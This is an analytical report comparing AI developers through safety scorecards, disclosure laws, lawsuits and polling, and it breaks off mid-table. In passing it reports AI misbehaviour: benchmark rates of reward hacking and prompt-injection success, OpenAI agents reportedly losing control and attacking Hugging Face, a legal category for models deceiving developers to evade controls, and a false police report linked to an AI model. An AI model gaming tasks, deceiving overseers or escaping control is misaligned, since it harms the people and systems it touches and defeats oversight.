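Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They split the disagreement into three parts: which subjects an agency covers (scope), how it assesses each subject (measurement) and how much each subject counts (weight).

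DeepSeek's two ranks differ mostly because the scorecards cover different subjects. It released its model's weights and disclosed a fair amount about the computing behind it, so it earned 75% of the points for information about the model and 44% of those for computing. The Safety Index hardly covers either subject. DeepSeek earned nothing for monitoring after release or for helping customers limit risks, and the institute's reviewers found no safety framework and little evidence of testing. By contrast, xAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built Grok, but its safety framework lifted it above DeepSeek and Mistral on the Safety Index.

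Both indexes cover whistleblowing, but they measure it differently. On the Transparency Index, a company earns its point by disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers. The institute's reviewers also looked at the quality of the policy and at the company's record. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

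Weights can change a ranking even if every indicator's score stays the same. The Transparency Index counts every indicator equally, so subjects with more indicators count more. Wan and colleagues also give each company's average across 15 main subjects, and by that measure Meta (37%) overtakes DeepSeek (33%). Using these averages raises the correlation with the Safety Index from 0.79 to 0.86.

The Safety Index weights every domain equally, regardless of how many indicators it contains. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4% of the overall grade and each information sharing indicator less than 2%.

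Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement between the agencies they studied to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. Scope probably matters more for the two AI indexes, because one of them covers only disclosure. Repeating the calculation for the indexes would require a score for each indicator, but the institute's reviewers grade whole domains.

A rough comparison of the Transparency Index with the institute's information sharing grades alone, with equal grades treated as ties, gives a correlation of 0.75, slightly lower than for the overall scores. The two indexes measure openness differently. The institute's indicators include positions on regulation and reports to the G7 but not training data, where most companies on the Transparency Index score worst.

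The sustainability study also found that agencies with a good overall opinion of a company tended to score it well on individual subjects. The institute's reviewers could do the same, since they know which company they are grading and have wide discretion. An overall opinion is less likely to affect answers to yes-or-no questions about published documents.

### Other scorecards

Several smaller projects each compare developers on one subject. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, which assesses what developers do to avert catastrophic risks, and AI Safety Claims, which tracks the companies' own safety claims. Both depend largely on him, and he last updated them in September 2025, according to the institute.

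The Safety Index draws on both AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, so the three are not fully independent. The institute used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research as evidence on existential safety, adding newer work and companies that the list left out. For the safety frameworks domain, it took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, but its own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic came first in both SaferAI's study and that domain, but this is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give.

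Scorecards don't always put Anthropic first. OpenAI finished narrowly ahead of it in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests what models do rather than what companies publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

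Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The results for Argon and 3.8 Flash, which are different models, are so far apart that it is hard to give Google a single grade for safety. A customer choosing an AI agent would learn more from the two numbers than from the institute's C.

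### Objections to the scorecards

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on risks that it also campaigns about. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could reasonably complain that it loses marks for disagreeing with the institute.

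The two indicators can't have changed many grades, though. If all ten information sharing indicators counted equally, going from an F to an A+ on one would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. That is far less than Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI, but it could matter for companies that are almost tied, such as Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

The Future of Life Institute's views probably have more influence through its choice of domains and reviewers. Existential risk strategy makes up a sixth of every grade, though the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly include it. Two of the seven reviewers, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur, founded advocacy organisations.

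These choices lower everyone's grades more than they change the order. Anthropic would stay first if the institute dropped any one of the six domains. The Transparency Index, which has no existential safety domain, ranks the same three companies ahead of the other five. A reader who thinks the institute is too pessimistic can therefore ignore the Fs for existential safety and still use most of the ranking.

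Two members of the Transparency Index team also have outside ties. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025. The team says that it had finalised all scores by then, that he took no further part and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped to write the EU's Code of Practice. The team publishes its reasons for each score, so outsiders can look for bias.

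Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, might object that the criteria suit closed models better. One Safety Index indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing its safeguards by retraining a model. A company that gives away the weights can do little to stop this. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model closely, a benefit the grades may not fully reflect.

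But openness doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Developers that release open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Meta had a framework while it was releasing open models. On the Transparency Index, companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for those with closed ones. Mistral scored 18 for Medium 3, which it had not released openly. Customers may also have good reason to consider openness when they judge safety, since open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests.

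A more serious worry is that scorecards reward companies for describing safety instead of achieving it. The institute admits that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business buyers that the institute's grades don't certify how safely particular models perform in use.

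Companies can earn points on the Transparency Index by disclosing that they don't know something, if they name who does. Wan and colleagues adopted this rule so that companies would not lose points for information that another company holds. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although it doesn't know how much its business customers use its models or for what. The rule is fair to companies, but the public learns nothing about usage from Writer's score.

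Disclosure is still worth grading, because outsiders can't check a practice that nobody has described. But IBM's 95 is a score for disclosure, and it doesn't mean that IBM's models are twice as safe as Anthropic's.

### Do scores change what companies do?

The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that scores influence companies, because its team can see what companies publish while it is scoring them. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, after the team gave companies their initial scores and invited replies, they corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

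Some of the new disclosures were about security, a subject companies had mostly avoided. Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies on the Transparency Index had disclosed something, and Wan and colleagues partly credit their own index for this. The two groups of companies differ, however, and a description of security measures doesn't prove that the measures work.

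The evidence of this kind is weaker for the Safety Index. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five leading companies had answered its survey that winter. Five answered again in 2026, although xAI had dropped out. Meta's rise to fourth followed a fuller safety framework, which could have been a response to its poor grade in December or to new legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. The institute links the wave of updated frameworks to those deadlines.

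Companies can also avoid the pressure by declining to participate. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. The team scored six companies without their help, but ten others, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score, which may have embarrassed them less than a low score would have.

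## What do disclosure laws let regulators and the public compare?

Disclosure laws are mandatory, whereas companies can decline to take part in a scorecard, as many did with the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index. California and the EU already require the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and give officials more in confidence. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. How much these laws help with comparing developers depends on how similar the documents are and who can read them.

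### The four laws

The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Its information on New York and Illinois comes mainly from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

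| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Providers of general-purpose models; safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
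| What the public gets | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new model | The same two documents | The same two documents; a summary and redacted report of each yearly audit | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same two kinds of report | The same two kinds of report | The full framework and model reports; technical documentation on request; incident reports |
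| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
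| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

California requires a company with less than $500 million in revenue to publish only a short report on even a very powerful model, with items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The EU applies its safety duties regardless of revenue, and its threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's, so its law covers more developers.

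The maximum fines also differ greatly. For one violation, a company with $500 million in annual revenue could be fined up to $1 million in California, or 0.2% of its revenue. In the EU, a company with €500 million in annual revenue could be fined up to €15 million, or 3%. For a company a hundred times larger, the California maximum falls to 0.002% of revenue, while the EU maximum stays at 3%, or €1.5 billion.

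The three state laws require nearly the same publications. Morrison Foerster finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, and DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard emerging. Companies can therefore write one framework for all three states, and New York's law will probably add little new material when it takes effect.

California and New York both weakened earlier versions of their bills. Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million. An earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that audits could return under California's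 next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### What only officials see

When a large developer releases a model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If it uses a model only internally, it sends the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and state law exempts those summaries from public records requests. Someone who compares two developers' published reports may therefore learn nothing about their internal models, which can be much more capable than the ones they sell.

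The emergency office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", but SB 53 defines these narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

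It is unclear whether this definition required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, the year's best-known loss of control. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage, so only the last category seems to fit. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, not one designed to provoke deception, but the company could still dispute whether they deceived it or raised the risk of a catastrophe. The late amendments to SB 53 made it more likely that the attack fell outside California's reporting rules, because they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

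From 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public won't learn which company reported what. In New York, a new oversight office will evaluate developers' compliance and publish its findings every year, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Those reports may be more useful, because readers could compare companies if the reports name them.

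Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers may tell officials more if competitors can't read it. SB 53 also lets companies redact only certain information, such as trade secrets or security details, from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Under New York's original bill, the public would have seen a redacted safety plan and the attorney general could have read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general could then have checked whether the redactions were justified.

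The EU keeps more of its most useful information from the public. Companies that sign the Code of Practice record facts such as a model's size, training process and energy use on a standard form, which would make models fairly easy to compare. But they give the form to the EU's AI Office on request, and they only have to consider publishing it. The AI Act does require companies to publish a summary of their training data on a common template, but this helps copyright holders more than people who want to know whether a model is dangerous.

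### How a promise becomes enforceable

None of the three state laws sets an acceptable level of risk or requires a particular safeguard. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, such as capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights. It leaves the content to the company, but a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. If its framework promises a month of testing before a model's release and the developer tests for only a week, it has broken the law.

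The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks a promise in its framework therefore risks violating the law if it tells the public it kept that promise.

Companies can still weaken their promises, but having to publish the changes helps readers notice. After a material change to its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the version online may be out of date for up to a month.

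A developer can also choose which document contains its strictest promises. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework written to comply with the law and an older voluntary one. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, California may find it harder to enforce as part of the legally required framework. The ban on misleading statements still offers some protection, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

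### A precise clause and a vague one

Suppose two large developers in California each plan to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developer A's framework contains this clause:

> Before release, an outside team will attack our filters for at least 20 working days. We will not release the model if more than 1% of attacks succeed.

Developer B's framework is less specific:

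> We will carry out appropriate testing before release and may consider a delay where warranted.

Both companies test for 12 days, find that 3% of attacks succeed, and release the model anyway. The attorney general can use the test dates and results to prove that A broke its framework. A broke two promises, so if a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $2 million. B never promised to delay, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 12 days of testing was not "appropriate".

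If a case against A for both violations had an 80% chance of success, and a case against B for one violation had a 5% chance, the expected maximum fines would be $1.6 million for A and $50,000 for B. The public would face the same danger from both models, but A's lawyers would have a good argument for adopting B's wording at the next annual review.

The fine alone is probably too small to explain much vagueness. If eight more days of testing would cost A $10 million in sales, A would save money by releasing early even if it were certain to be fined $2 million. Large developers may worry more about a court case that exposes internal documents. Precise wording can also benefit a company, because it can earn higher marks on scorecards and business customers can rely on it.

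SB 53 requires B's framework to describe its thresholds adequately, and vague wording might not meet that requirement. If B told customers it had tested the model rigorously, the attorney general could argue that this was misleading.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how unclear wording can help a company defend itself. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. California doesn't seem to have fined the company over the release.

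A vague framework protects a company less under EU law than under California law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever they have promised, and the Code asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The AI Office could therefore object that B's 12 days of testing are inadequate. California's attorney general mostly has to show that a company broke its own framework.

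Illinois will add an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor will examine whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and Carahsoft reports that an auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, as it would in a voluntary compliance review.

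An auditor would have plenty to test at Developer A and little at Developer B, so B could easily get the better report. Readers would need to look at both the audit result and the framework being audited.

### Who signed the EU Code

The European Commission's list of the Code's signatories, first published in August 2025, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included none of the large Chinese developers.

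Companies have to follow the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. Those that sign have chosen the Code as their way of showing compliance. In return, the Commission said it would focus on whether they keep to the Code, and it warned that other companies might receive more requests for information. Signing may therefore reflect how a company wants to deal with the regulator more than how carefully it tests its models.

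A company's signature on the Code is a poor substitute for reading its safety documents. Meta didn't sign but publishes a safety framework, while Mistral signed the whole Code but had published no framework by June 2026. If any of Mistral's models counts as having systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office a framework, which the public might never see. If none does, the safety chapter requires little of it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of its models counts.

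### Voluntary counterparts

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched a questionnaire on how companies apply the code. The questions cover seven subjects, including risk evaluation, information security and governance. The first twenty organisations to respond included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI.

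Under the Hiroshima questionnaire, unlike the four laws, every participant answers the same safety questions in public, so a reader can compare two companies' answers side by side. But companies answer in their own words, and the OECD doesn't verify the answers. Two developers can both say they test for dangerous capabilities before release even if one spends a day on it and the other a month.

President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

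From 2028, a company that hired no external auditor would break the law in Illinois, whereas under the accord it would only break a pledge. The accord did bring in Meta and xAI, which had stayed out of the first Hiroshima reports. But because all six companies signed the same text, readers can only tell them apart by what each does afterwards. OpenAI has already presented its short projects with four outside evaluators as fulfilling its part of the accord.

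A voluntary pledge can gain some legal force if a company advertises it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US federal law against deceptive business practices, so a developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face legal action.

### How regulators have used their powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It can also test models itself. The Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send, so these requests may help the Commission compare developers without helping the public do so. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer under these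 powers.

On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, Reuters reported. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can order several companies to answer the same questions, as it did in 2025 when it asked seven companies about their companion chatbots. If it does so again, its staff could compare the developers' answers directly, which is difficult when each company is investigated separately.

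In the most significant action so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the case goes to trial, a court may have to examine whether OpenAI kept its promises.

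An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

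Bonta brought both claims under older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. He may have chosen these laws because they cover unsafe or misleading conduct even if an incident falls outside SB 53's narrow definitions. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

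He seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, one four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53. But the total can be much larger, because a court can find many violations of the unfair-competition law, for example by counting each misleading advertisement as one. In a California case about pelvic mesh implants, counting violations this way led to a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson.

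The investigation also showed that legal powers don't guarantee useful answers. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in the autumn. He complains that his office received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office says the full scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will keep doing so.

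Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is of little use for comparing developers, because no similar count is public for the others and the count depends on how many tests were run. A company with 80 incidents in a million test runs would have a rate of 0.008%. One with 10 incidents in 10,000 runs would have a rate of 0.1%, more than twelve times as high despite having fewer incidents.

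Four days before California sued, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI's successor. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents at more than one developer, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that ABC News linked to an Anthropic model.

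The organisations can't sue directly for a breach of SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its fines. But California's unfair-competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over conduct that another law forbids, if they have lost money or property because of it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI laws, whereas SB 53 has no comparable clause. Californian courts may therefore have to decide whether private groups can use a developer's published framework against it.

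Other states have mostly sued over harm to chatbot users. Florida, for example, accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing ChatGPT's risks and ignoring safety warnings, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Associated Press counted at least eight states with such lawsuits by November. These lawsuits may reveal what OpenAI knew about its product, but they don't test its safety framework.

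### Whether officials can compare developers

Officials need staff who understand the documents they receive. California sends its most sensitive AI reports to an emergency agency, which had not yet released an official reporting system in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. In the meantime, companies had to use the contact details on the agency's website. The attorney general's office was building its own AI expertise through a new programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

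New York has put its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, in charge of its disclosure law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make rules and enforce the law as broad. The department is used to examining confidential records from many companies at once, but it has less experience with AI models. In Illinois, incident reports and audits will go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

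The EU's AI Office is larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of the most powerful models. Developers can assign far more people to a single model than it can. The office can hire outside experts to help with evaluations, which may be the only practical way to check several companies in the same year.

Differences in format are easier to fix. SB 53 lets a company put its transparency report inside a system card, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois does too. This saves companies work, but one developer may put its test results in a table on page 5 while another scatters them over 200 pages. The laws also don't require developers to run the same tests or report the same measurements, so an official with every document may still be unable to tell which model is safer.

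New York's disclosures could become easier to compare than other states' if its financial regulator used its rule-making power to require a common form. A useful form might require every developer to report the number of incidents, the number of test runs, the length of outside testing and the name of the person who approved the release. The Illinois audits might also become more comparable if auditors settled on common methods, as financial auditors have. The first reports aren't due until 2028.

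Federal law could change these plans first. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules that he considered burdensome. The order can't repeal those rules, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Thirty-six state attorneys general had already urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't seem to have passed a law overriding SB 53 or its counterparts.

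New York has prepared for federal rules to replace some of its own by letting its new office accept them as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. A broader federal law could give readers one national format for comparing developers, but it could also remove the Illinois audit requirement before anyone has published a report under it.

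## How well do the public and the press tell developers apart?

Laws and scorecards can only help people compare AI developers they have heard of. Most American voters know the name OpenAI, about half know Anthropic and few know xAI. Fewer than half of voters can name a company they trust most to develop AI responsibly. They usually learn about a scorecard from a news story, which may simplify the results or get them wrong.

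### Who has heard of which company

Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, reported a survey that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran with the polling firm YouGov from 13 to 20 March 2026. They asked 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's online panel which companies on a list they had heard of. The list included an invented company, Moros, to catch people who tick everything. Only 1.8% said they had heard of it, so false claims of recognition probably explain little of the other results.

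Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults a similar question, but about AI tools and models. Most of the answer options named a product and the company behind it.

| Developer | Caltech: had heard of the company | Verasight: had heard of the product | Verasight's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | 83% | Google Gemini |
| Meta | At least 92% | 67% | Meta AI / Llama |
| Microsoft | At least 92% | 66% | Microsoft Copilot |
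| OpenAI | 74% | 90% | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | 47% | 51% | Claude (Anthropic) |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% | DeepSeek |
| xAI | 15% | 51% | Grok (xAI / Elon Musk) |

The xAI figure more than triples because people could tick the box if they recognised Grok, xAI or Elon Musk. The figures for Google, Meta and Microsoft fall, since many people who have used their services for years don't know their AI products.

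The two surveys also questioned different people at different times, and registered voters probably follow the news more closely than adults in general. DeepSeek provides a rough check because the company and its chatbot share a name, and its figure was 11 points lower in Verasight's survey. If the other differences between the surveys lowered every company's figure by 11 points, naming the product would have added 47 points for xAI, 27 for OpenAI and 15 for Anthropic. That assumption is crude, since DeepSeek may have faded from the news between March and June.

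Awareness of the newer companies also varies by education, party and gender. In the Caltech survey, voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high school education or less. The education gap was 20 points for OpenAI and about 12 for xAI, but no more than 8 for any of the five large technology companies. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic and 10 points more likely to have heard of OpenAI, but there was no substantial party gap for xAI. Men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic or xAI.

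Alvarez and colleagues didn't ask voters how they knew of a company. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news around the time of the survey, so some may have learned its name only a few weeks earlier. Few people know Anthropic from using its product, Claude. Among people in Verasight's survey who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the previous 30 days, and 45% had used ChatGPT.

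### Whom people trust

Someone can know a company's name without having any opinion of it. Pollsters asked for opinions in very different ways in five surveys: Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the Harris reputation ranking published by Axios, Anthropic's survey of the American public (2026), and a CNBC and Generation Lab poll covered in Wilkins' *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026).

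| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veleonis | Veleonis, an advisory firm, and co/efficient, a polling and messaging firm | 1,566 registered voters, by text message and landline, 2–4 May 2026 | Which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly |
| Slingshot Strategies | A political consultancy | 1,087 adults, who recorded spoken answers, 23 March–3 April 2026 | Whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies |
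| Axios Harris Poll 100 | Axios and The Harris Poll | Members of the American public, 2026 | The reputations of the 100 most visible brands |
| CNBC/Generation Lab | CNBC, with the research firm Generation Lab | 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, published August 2026 | Which of nine technology leaders they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" |
| Anthropic | YouGov, for Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, online, November–December 2025 | Whom they trusted to make decisions about AI |

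In the Veleonis poll, 59% of voters either chose none of the eight companies or were unsure. Google came first with only 10%. The same voters were evidently willing to pick a company when they had a view, since 54% named Google as the company they trusted most for online search and 34% named Apple for privacy on phones.

However, the 59% combines people who considered all eight companies and trust none of them, which is an opinion about the industry, with people who are unsure and may never have thought about it. Google's lead may also be partly due to its familiar products, because Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were all viewed positively, by an average of 20 points. Veleonis and co/efficient both sell advice on public opinion, so a finding that AI companies have a trust problem is good for their business.

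Slingshot's survey is better evidence of what people already have in mind, because respondents had to answer in their own words. Although Slingshot reminded them which company makes which product, most had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and whether a company put profit first. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and xAI drew the most negative comments. Several people praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses, but "several" is too vague to compare with the percentages in other polls.

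People had clearer reactions once Slingshot described something a company had done. In one question, Slingshot explained that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted Anthropic and signed a deal with OpenAI. People in both parties praised the refusal, and some thought better of Anthropic because of the blacklisting. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said, "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal."

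These answers show how people react to a short summary of the dispute, not how many had already heard of it. Slingshot also ended by asking what respondents thought about AI in war, so they could answer without judging Anthropic. It didn't mention media reports, cited in an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story on NDTV, that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. That information might have changed their minds. When Slingshot next asked about the military using AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, without naming a developer, supporters were the largest group.

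Opinions of xAI seem to depend heavily on its owner, Elon Musk. Slingshot found that people's views of Grok had less to do with the chatbot than with how they already felt about Musk. It also quoted his warnings that AI is an existential risk and asked people whether they trusted him to manage that risk. A majority did not, and several pointed out unprompted that he was also building the technology he was warning about.

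### Why the polls disagree

Anthropic's standing varies widely from poll to poll. It ranked 15th of 100 brands in the Axios Harris poll, while OpenAI ranked 68th. But in the Veleonis poll, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 20 to 42 points for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and X/xAI.

In past years, Harris has had people rate only companies they were familiar with. If it did so again, most of those who had never heard of Anthropic didn't affect its rank. That can't fully explain a net rating far below zero, because people with no opinion of a company should pull its rating towards zero. Some voters in the Veleonis poll may have known little about Anthropic and judged it as just another AI company. In that poll, 68% were more concerned than excited about AI.

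The Harris results also show that the party more familiar with a company doesn't always rate it higher. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have heard of OpenAI in the Caltech survey, but Republicans gave it a reputation score 12 points higher in the Harris poll. The parties' reputation scores for Anthropic differed by only one point, even though far more Democrats than Republicans had heard of it.

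Polls about individual leaders also conflict. The next table compares net views in the Veleonis poll with the share of young adults in the CNBC poll who said they didn't trust each leader. The CNBC figures come from Wilkins, Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, which give slightly different numbers for Dario Amodei.

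| Leader | Registered voters: positive minus negative views | Ages 18 to 34: don't trust |
|---|---|---|
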